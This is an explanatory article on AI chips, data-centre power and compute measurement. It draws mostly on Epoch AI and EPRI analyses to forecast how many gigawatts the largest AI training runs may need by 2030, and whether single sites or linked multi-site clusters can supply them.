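# Power and data-centre capacity for AI training to 2030, and the competition for compute

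## How are AI computing capacity and its power use measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips, which companies install by the hundred thousand in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. "Compute" means the computing capacity available for AI, or the amount of calculation done with it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and the compute behind the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the chips, power and money that go into AI, and it produces many of the public figures on the subject. Growth at that rate is limited by the supply of chips, the electricity to run them, the money to pay for both, and towns' willingness to have data centres nearby. While compute stays scarce,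 companies, scientists and governments compete for it.

Most debate about those limits uses gigawatts and "H100-equivalents". Two accurate power figures for the same chips can differ by a factor of two or more, depending on what they include.

### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of computers with AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The chips working on a large job constantly exchange data, so builders pack them close together in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary data-centre rack. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates this to the power use of 100 American homes. Fans can't remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to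 the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. A substation and backup generators, mostly diesel, are also outside.

Training is the job that needs the most chips at once. The computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A recent frontier training run takes about 10^26 arithmetic operations (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). The experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that precede the final run together use many times as much compute. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's prompt. One chatbot response takes roughly 10^14 operations, so a frontier training run involves about as much arithmetic as a trillion responses.

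The same building can do all of this work, and its owner can divide its computing capacity among several users. The size of a data centre therefore sets only an upper limit on how large a training run inside it can be.

### FLOP, FLOP per second and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures how much computation a training run uses, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip is.

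The usual yardstick for speed is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP) on chips equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s. At full rated speed, those chips would perform 2 × 10^20 operations per second and finish the training in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run of that size takes longer.

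To add up different chips, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a speed that applies only when the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation. This doubles the number, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves it. A GB200 contains two B200 chips, so confusing the two can make a count wrong by a factor of two.

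The H100-equivalent also measures only arithmetic, while inference often depends as much on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and pass it to neighbouring chips. Epoch AI built a separate index in November 2026 to capture this. By that index, capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The H100-equivalent is decent for comparing training capacity, but it understates recent growth in the number of customers a company can serve.

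### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used. It equals a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of a million US homes. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a unit of energy. Drawing one gigawatt for a full year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 TWh.

Epoch AI estimates that data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW facility uses between 5.3 and 7 TWh a year. The share appears to be lower across data centres of every kind. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts their worldwide capacity at 120 GW, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency also expects their annual consumption to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That implies about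 500 TWh before the doubling, or an average draw of 57 GW, which is a little under half of the capacity. Converting annual terawatt-hours directly into gigawatts therefore gives only about half the capacity that has to be built.

Data-centre capacity can be measured as IT power or facility power. IT power is the power available to chips, servers and networking. Facility power is the whole site's capacity, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power, called peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), is about 1.2 at the sites of hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners, such as Google and Amazon. Epoch AI assumes 1.4 for other operators.

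### From chip sales to 30 gigawatts

Follow the power of a single chip with a rating of 1,000 watts, about what the newest ones draw at full load. Epoch AI worked out the overheads from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems and from industry data on cooling:

| Part of the data centre | Multiplier | Running total | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | | 1,000 W | 41% |
| Rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage, links between chips) | × 1.53 | 1,530 W | 22% |
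| Other IT equipment (network switches, management computers) | × 1.14 | 1,744 W | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | × 1.4 | 2,442 W | 29% |

So each watt of chip needs about 2.44 watts of facility, and the chip's own share is 1 ÷ 2.44, or 41%.

The best-known estimate of AI's worldwide power capacity comes from Epoch AI, which applied this arithmetic to all recorded sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2022 to the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of each type sold by the chip's rated power, meaning the most it can draw for a sustained period, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for everything else in the data centre. The result was about 30 GW, close to the 31 GW that New York State needs at its peak. The chips themselves account for 12 GW of this. The companies had shipped roughly 20 million chips by then, so the average is 600 watts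 per chip, which is plausible for a mix of older chips of 200 to 700 watts and newer ones of about 1,000.

When the sales data came out in January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power at "over 10 gigawatts". This is consistent with the 30 GW figure because it counts only the chips, before the multiplier is applied.

The 30 GW figure is best read as an upper limit. It is the power the chips would draw if they all ran at full power at once, and it includes chips once they are delivered, though some take months to go into service. It also includes retired chips, though these are few compared with recent purchases. It does leave out chips from small manufacturers such as Cerebras and Groq, but these would add little.

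The multiplier is the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from one Nvidia system, but the estimate applies it to all chips, including Google's and Amazon's own, which run in buildings that waste less power. With a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the multiplier falls to 2.1, the world total falls to 25 GW, and the chips' share of power rises to 48%. This explains most of the gap between the estimate and Ritchie's figure in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, which is that chips can take 50% to 60% of the energy in hyperscale data centres. The rest of the gap may come from counting energy over a year, because cooling uses less power on average than on the hottest day. Google's average PUE for 2025 was 1.09, which would put the chips' share at 53%. A share of about 40% is therefore right for a typical Nvidia site at its peak but too low for the most efficient owners.

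### Why a "gigawatt campus" may hold much less

Companies announce data centres by their final size, usually in facility power, because that is the power they must get from a utility or build power plants to supply. The power used by working chips is lower than the announced figure, which includes capacity that is not yet running and power for cooling and other equipment.

Overhead is one reason that power figures for the same data centre differ. The developer of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, planned a campus of 1.2 GW. Dividing this by 1.4 to remove overhead leaves about 860 MW for computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives Abilene 824 MW of working IT power in November 2026. The site had therefore come close to its planned size, although a reader who compared 824 MW with 1.2 GW would think about a third of it was missing.

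The other deduction is for time, and it is often much larger. Data centres open building by building, over months or years. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's US Stargate programme is on course to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was in operation in April 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI once expected to need 3.3 GW of facility power, is projected to have 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. In late 2026 it was not among the five largest sites in operation, so it had less than the 636 MW of the fifth-largest. Plans can also shrink. The developer of the Goodnight data centre in Texas cut its construction plans from seven buildings to perhaps three or four.

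Data-centre owners seldom publish their working IT power, so outsiders estimate it, often from cooling equipment. All the power the computers draw becomes heat, and the chillers and cooling towers that remove it are visible from above. Epoch AI's analysts count the units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and calculate the IT power from that. They check the result against building permits and, where they can, against the number of chips. At Google's Omaha site, they estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The estimates for Abilene agreed less closely, with six ranging from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 300 MW site from a gigawatt one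 but not to determine which of two similar sites is bigger.

### More compute from the same watts

The amount of compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, uses Amazon's Trainium chips and has 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's count, Abilene has a fifth less power but about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, so it gets over 50% more computing out of each megawatt.

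Newer chips usually do better. Suppose an owner has 100 MW for the chips alone. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 has a rating of 400 watts and does a bit less than a third of an H100's work, so 100 MW of them come to about 79,000 H100-equivalents. With the H100 of 2022, at 700 watts, the same power gives 143,000. With Google's TPU v6e, which reached data centres in 2024 and needs only 380 watts, it gives 244,000. (The ratings and speeds are those in the chip data of Epoch AI.)

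The computing that leading AI chips do per watt has grown by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which means it doubles about every two years. Some newer evidence points to slightly slower growth. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computing per watt as the A100 did four years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a gain of 32% a year. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold each year, so its compute per watt rose by about a third each year. If progress stays between 32% and 40% a year, a gigawatt of new chips in 2030 will do three to four times as much computing as a gigawatt installed in 2026.

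Chips may not keep getting faster at the same rate. Part of the past speed-up came from using less precise numbers, since halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the operations per second. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so they have little room to go lower.

Efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for electricity, because the computing power companies buy is growing faster than chips' efficiency. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while their energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, so the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year.

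### Where things stood in late 2026

In early December 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power. The IEA, which tracks 93 large AI sites, estimated their capacity at 17 GW in September. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. If the listed sites' share of power equals their share of compute, the world total was about 44 GW of facility power, but could have been from 26 to 68 GW. The middle of that range is consistent with 30 GW a year earlier and a growing stock of chips.

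The largest working site in early December was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. On November 6, New Carlisle was still larger.

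## How much power will the largest training run draw in 2030?

The usual forecast is that the largest single training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It comes from *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit American energy research organisation. The paper also forecasts 1 to 2 GW for 2028. Colossus 2, the largest working site of late 2026, has about 1.7 GW, assuming 40% overhead. All these figures are peak facility power.

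The top of the range is four times the bottom because a fairly small difference in yearly growth, 2.9-fold versus 2.2-fold, compounds over five years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the yearly growth rate.

### The formula behind the forecast

The total FLOP of a training run equals the power it draws, times the computing its chips do per unit of energy, times the length of the run. A run's power is therefore its total FLOP divided by the other two. The same relation holds for growth rates:

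growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in run length)

If each year training compute grows 4.5-fold, chips do 40% more computing per watt and runs get 15% longer, then power draw grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year.

That is faster than past growth, which EPRI puts at about 2.3 by dividing 4 by 1.4 × 1.26. Estimates from the hardware behind the largest models since 2018 give 2.2. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) also gives 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 2.6. The forecast is higher mainly because Epoch AI expects runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, so developers will need more chips for the same amount of computing.

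Epoch AI's forecast assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9), efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs lengthen by 10–20%. The researchers drew random values from these ranges many times, each time dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and in run length. The median result was 2.6-fold growth in power a year, and 80% of results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. The most extreme combinations would give 2.0 or 3.3, but the three inputs are seldom all at their extremes together.

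### From growth rates to gigawatts

EPRI's main text puts the starting point at around 100 MW in early 2025. That doesn't quite reproduce the published range, since 100 MW growing for five years at those rates comes to 5 to 21 GW. The number that works is in an appendix. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the models that ranked among the five largest when they came out, then raised the line to about the 80th percentile of the scatter, to approximate the biggest run instead of a typical large one. The raised line stands at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Compounding from there gives:

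| Growth per year | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 0.9 GW | 4.1 GW | 9 GW |
| 2.6-fold | 1.4 GW | 9.5 GW | 25 GW |
| 2.9-fold | 2.0 GW | 16.4 GW | 48 GW |

The columns for the start of 2028 and the start of 2030 match the published ranges, so "by 2030" means the beginning of that year. Figures for the end of 2030 would be more than twice as high.

The starting point is also on the low side. xAI trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, which drew around 150 MW, nearly twice the trendline value. From 150 MW, even 2.2-fold annual growth reaches 7.7 GW at the start of 2030.

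Other extrapolations give similar figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need about 9 GW. It uses a slower growth rate, with power doubling each year, but starts from a larger machine. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects growth of 2.1-fold a year, to roughly 10 GW. These forecasts draw on overlapping data about past models and clusters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

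### Will training compute keep growing four- to fivefold a year?

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended "4–5x a year" as the baseline for forecasts, and EPRI's 4.2x is at the low end of that range. Epoch AI now reports fivefold growth a year for leading language models, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

Recent growth has been less steady. In September 2026 the largest run with a public estimate was still Grok 4, fourteen months after its release. OpenAI's training runs had even shrunk for a while, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two explanations: AI companies had run out of chips and had to wait for new data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Both suggest that the slowdown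 is temporary, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

Only outsiders' estimates are available for the training runs of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* gives one that covers Anthropic's Mythos, among other models. It assumes that a company with 1 to 2 GW in total devotes 300 MW to the run, enough to power about 200,000 H100s. At full speed, these chips would perform 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. At an average of 40% of that speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months.

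The 300 MW is an assumption and could easily be wrong by half, but the result fits the older trend well. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. Growing fourfold a year, the largest run would reach 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP three years later. Growing fivefold a year, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27. If the estimate is about right, the compute used in the largest runs is growing about fourfold a year.

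*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, 15 times as large as in 2026, or 3.9-fold growth a year. Under the formula, if chips improve by 40% a year and runs stay at three months, the 2028 run needs 15 ÷ 1.4² = 7.7 times as much power as the 300 MW run, or 2.3 GW. If runs lengthen by 15% a year, it needs 1.7 GW. This projection is therefore at or just above the top of EPRI's range for 2028.

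The main argument for a slowdown is that larger expansions of compute take longer to complete. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes around six months, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next expansion therefore have to wait longer each time. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035, instead of around 2030 as on the old trend. The argument applies to a company's total compute, so developers might keep training runs growing fivefold for another year or two by giving them a larger share of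 it.

That analysis put the growth of OpenAI's compute stock at about 2.2-fold a year, based on the company's spending. Spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, so threefold spending growth buys roughly 4.5 times as much compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI's power capacity tripled yearly to reach 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which is faster than EPRI's top growth rate for the power draw of a single training run.

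A harder problem is that runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of all installed AI compute. On EPRI's middle assumptions, the computing speed a run needs grows about 3.7-fold a year (4.2 ÷ 1.15). The installed stock was growing 2.3-fold a year when Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, and grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If those rates hold for five years, one run will occupy between 14% and 25% of the world's AI compute. That is possible, but the industry would have to concentrate its chips far more than it does now. For the rest of the decade, training compute seems more likely to grow nearly fourfold a year than fivefold, with some chance of slower growth.

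### How long can a run get?

Developers can also do more computing with the same chips by running them for longer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and xAI may have trained Grok 3 for about 120 days. Falcon-180B's 180-day run is the longest disclosed among recent large models. Run lengths have grown by 26% a year among notable models since 2010 and by about 50% a year among the very largest since 2018. If they grow by 15% a year, EPRI's middle assumption, a 100-day run would become a 200-day run in five years.

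The length of a training run has an economic limit, because a developer with a release date in mind can either start early on today's chips and methods or wait and start with better ones. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* treats this as a problem of choosing the best starting date. Its simplest model assumes that hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and that a run keeps the hardware and algorithms it started with. A run of length L then delivers useful computing in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. This makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and the best length 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months. Language-model runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020,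 and at that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027.

In practice, developers seem to keep training runs much shorter than this. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Rivals release new models every few months, and a company halfway through a nine-month run has no new model to release in response.

Power demand then depends on how developers respond to the lost time. Suppose runs stop getting longer and efficiency improves by 42% a year, the middle of EPRI's range. If developers keep compute growing 4.2-fold a year, they must add chips fast enough for power to triple each year, and the largest run draws 18 GW at the start of 2030. If they let power grow at the historical 2.2-fold rate instead, compute grows only 3.1-fold a year, or about 300-fold over five years rather than 1,300-fold. Epoch AI calls this an important uncertainty in the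 forecast, because the division treats the inputs as independent when a limit on one may change another.

Recent construction suggests the slower path. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. With efficiency improving 42% a year, that implies power growth of about 2.3-fold a year, close to the bottom of EPRI's range. The largest run's power could grow faster than this if developers spread the run across several sites.

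### What lower precision adds

EPRI's estimates of efficiency gains range from 33% to 52% a year. The low figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of graphics chips and 40% for the leading AI chips. The high figure adds a switch from 16-bit training, the norm for models up to 2025, to 8-bit. The switch doubles efficiency, which is equivalent to a 15% gain each year for five years, and 1.33 × 1.15 gives roughly the 52%.

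With middle values for compute and run length, the largest run at the start of 2030 draws 12.5 GW without the switch and 6.2 GW with it.

Developers have probably already switched to 8-bit training. *My picture of the present in AI* treats it as the norm at the frontier now, partly because Nvidia designed its newest chips to favour it. If so, the lower half of EPRI's range becomes more plausible, but developers have already made this gain, so efficiency should grow more slowly from here unless they move to 4-bit training. The gain may also fall short of the full factor of two, since less precise numbers can make training less effective. A company with a gigawatt available may also use the gain to train a larger model instead of drawing less power.

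### The four limits of 2024

Before the EPRI paper, the main reference was Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study from 2024. It asked how large a run could be by the end of the decade if money were no obstacle, and looked at four constraints:

| Constraint | Expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
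| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | delays between and within chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A token is a word or piece of a word, or a comparable piece of an image or recording. Latency sets a limit because training proceeds in steps, each of which takes some minimum time. In each step, the chips process a batch of data and update the model before starting the next batch. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the model learns little extra from them.

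Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible in 2030, and that power would be the first limit on size, followed by chips. It estimated the power needed by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

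Two years on, the compute projection still looks good. Starting from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2026, fourfold growth a year reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP around the end of 2029. The power estimate may be too low, because it assumes that longer runs will cut power draw to a third. If runs stay as short as they seem to be now, that reduction disappears and the same calculation gives 17 GW.

Projected training runs are also getting closer to limits that looked remote in 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* found that moving data within and between chips could hold back runs larger than about 10^28 FLOP, unless developers can greatly enlarge their batches. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run twice that size for 2028, which would ideally use 4.5 times as much data as will be available. Neither problem would necessarily stop the run, and developers can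 generate training data with existing models. But either could make a very large run a worse use of money, in which case the power forecast would be too high for reasons unrelated to electricity.

### Cost, and what policymakers have made of the forecast

*AI in 2030* estimates what would be required if existing trends continue. Training the largest model of 2030 would take about 10^29 FLOP, on a cluster costing around $200 billion. Only part of that, some billions of dollars, would count towards a single model, because the chips would be used for other work afterwards. Epoch AI describes the run as 1,000 times larger than those of 2025's leading models, though it is 200 times larger than Grok 4's. Costs have since risen faster than the two- to threefold a year given in the report, and Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold.

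The power figures reached governments through an international survey of AI science. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), raised this to 4 to 16 GW. One passage in the 2026 edition has compute for the largest models growing 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, while another has it growing about 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five, so it is worth checking which period a quoted figure covers.

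The 2026 edition also goes further than EPRI on supply. It concludes that the US is likely to build enough power infrastructure for runs on the scale of 10 GW, and that energy will probably not hold back compute before the end of the decade. EPRI calls it unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030, even with training spread over several places. For EPRI's forecast, Epoch AI projected what developers would want if trends continued and did not model in detail whether the electricity could be delivered. Even if the grid can provide 10 GW, that covers only the lower and middle part of the range.

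Epoch AI published no revised forecast in November or early December 2026. Newer evidence on site growth and 8-bit training suggests that power draw will grow at close to its historical rate of 2.2-fold a year, and the size of recent runs suggests a starting point above 80 MW. Growth at that rate from 300 MW at the start of 2026 gives 7 GW at the start of 2030. If developers can get the power, 5 to 10 GW is therefore a better guess than either end of the published range.

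## Can one site hold the largest runs, or must they be spread out?

A run of 5 to 10 GW at the start of 2030 would need three to six times the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest site of late 2026. For one site to hold it, the largest data centre would have to grow 1.4- to 1.8-fold a year until then. Growth over the past two years was faster, but construction plans for 2028 imply growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Developers could instead link several sites, which is harder to engineer but makes it easier to find the power.

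### How fast the largest site is growing

Epoch AI's September 2026 history of the largest AI data centres by IT power lists six openings or expansions that had set a new record since mid-2024, three of them at New Carlisle. A line fitted to the logarithms of the six sizes gives growth of 2.3 times a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7), or a doubling every ten months. The table adds the five further records in the construction plans and shows the fitted size for each date.

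| Date | Site | IT power (MW) | Trend (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,300 |
| February 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 1,700 |
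| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 | 3,400 |
| March 2028 (planned) | New Carlisle | 1,925 | 4,100 |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 4,600 |

New Carlisle had reached 1,037 MW by early November 2026. A month later Colossus 2 was ahead again at 1,246 MW, below the trend of about 1,400 MW. The sites planned for 2028 come to only half the trend.

Many of these sizes are estimates based on the cooling units visible in satellite images. The estimates use a model that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A unit's true capacity can be half or twice the model's prediction, depending on how its owner runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was 77% to 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on the same figures.

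Air-quality permits help estimate a site's peak power demand because they list its diesel generators. Backup capacity is often close to peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less. Chip counts give the most reliable estimate but are harder to obtain.

The worst errors come from misreading images. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for Fairwater Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them, and estimates for those sites must use other evidence. Epoch AI publishes its method, so outsiders can check much of this, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images.

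### Is growth slowing in 2028?

The three sites planned for 2028 are improbably small by the trend's margin of error, falling between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles. But that margin is calculated from only six points, whose sizes are themselves estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one date in five to be off by more than six months. Epoch AI refitted the line 10,000 times with random errors in both sizes and dates and got growth rates from 1.5- to 2.9-fold a year. At the slower rates, all five future sites would be on trend. A line with a bend fits the eleven points better, with growth of 1.5-fold a year after the bend, but all the points after the bend were still plans.

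The plans could also change, because companies can build a gigawatt in about two years. The developer of Abilene planned to reach 1.2 GW two years after breaking ground. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The fastest was Colossus 2, which xAI expected to take 12 months but took about 16. According to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), an ordinary data-centre shell takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, and power often takes longer to arrive. Epoch AI's database includes a planned site only once construction has started, so an expansion begun in 2027 could still raise the 2028 figures.

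Delays have been more common than early completions, though. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February, Meta's Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. New Carlisle passed 1 GW around March and Colossus 2 by June. Abilene had done so by November, but Prometheus apparently had not. Epoch AI's expected completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin has also moved from September 2027 to May 2028. The 2028 sites may therefore open later than planned, which would put them even further below the trend.

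With 20% overhead, Fairwater Wisconsin's 2,263 MW of IT power comes to 2.7 GW of facility power. If growth does slow to 1.5-fold a year, the largest site at the start of 2030 would have about 5.3 GW, enough for a run at the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW forecast but not for one in the middle. If growth continued at 2.3-fold, the largest site would have about 20 GW and could hold any run in the range.

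Either way, the run would need most of the site to itself, but some sites are shared. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. A company that could spare only half of a 5.3 GW campus for a 4 GW run would need about 1.35 GW elsewhere.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

The largest site's computing capacity has grown faster than its power, at 3.3-fold a year against 2.3-fold, because new sites also get better chips. The ratio of the two rates, 1.4, matches the yearly gain in the chips' energy efficiency. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects the same effect at a single site, where IT power should rise from 237 to 395 MW between September 2026 and late 2028 while compute rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

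The plans for 2028 look less like a slowdown when measured by computing capacity rather than power. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record for computing capacity at a single site to stall until the second half of 2027, then return to its trend as new sites opened. But if the largest site's power grows only 1.5-fold a year, its computing capacity will grow about 2.1-fold a year. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so the largest runs would still outgrow single sites before long.

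### How training across several sites works

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy is split across many chips, which exchange partial results many times during every training step. According to *Agora* (2026), large-scale training relies on links with delays of under ten microseconds and speeds of hundreds of gigabits per second. A signal in optical fibre takes five microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the chips that share one copy have to be close together.

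Separate copies can be much further apart. Each site holds a complete copy of the model, and a training step then goes as follows:

1. Each site processes its share of a batch of training data.
2. From the results, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts).
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
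4. Every site makes the same adjustment to its copy and starts on the next batch.

If each site holds its own copy of the model, only the gradients have to travel between sites, once per batch. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) uses the same arrangement within one cluster that fills several buildings, with each copy of the model kept inside its own building.

Unless sites exchange gradients while the chips are computing, every chip is idle until the last gradient arrives. According to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), even tens to hundreds of kilometres of fibre can significantly reduce the share of time the chips are working. The effect depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. A delay of 20 milliseconds is trivial if they compute for five seconds, but serious if they compute for a tenth of a second.

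### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run at the scale expected for 2030, spread across 23 data centres in the eastern US. Each would be built next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and the plants' combined spare capacity is about 10 GW. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites. Together they would hold 3.7 million Nvidia chips, enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

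The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step can last 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allots 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, to exchanging gradients.

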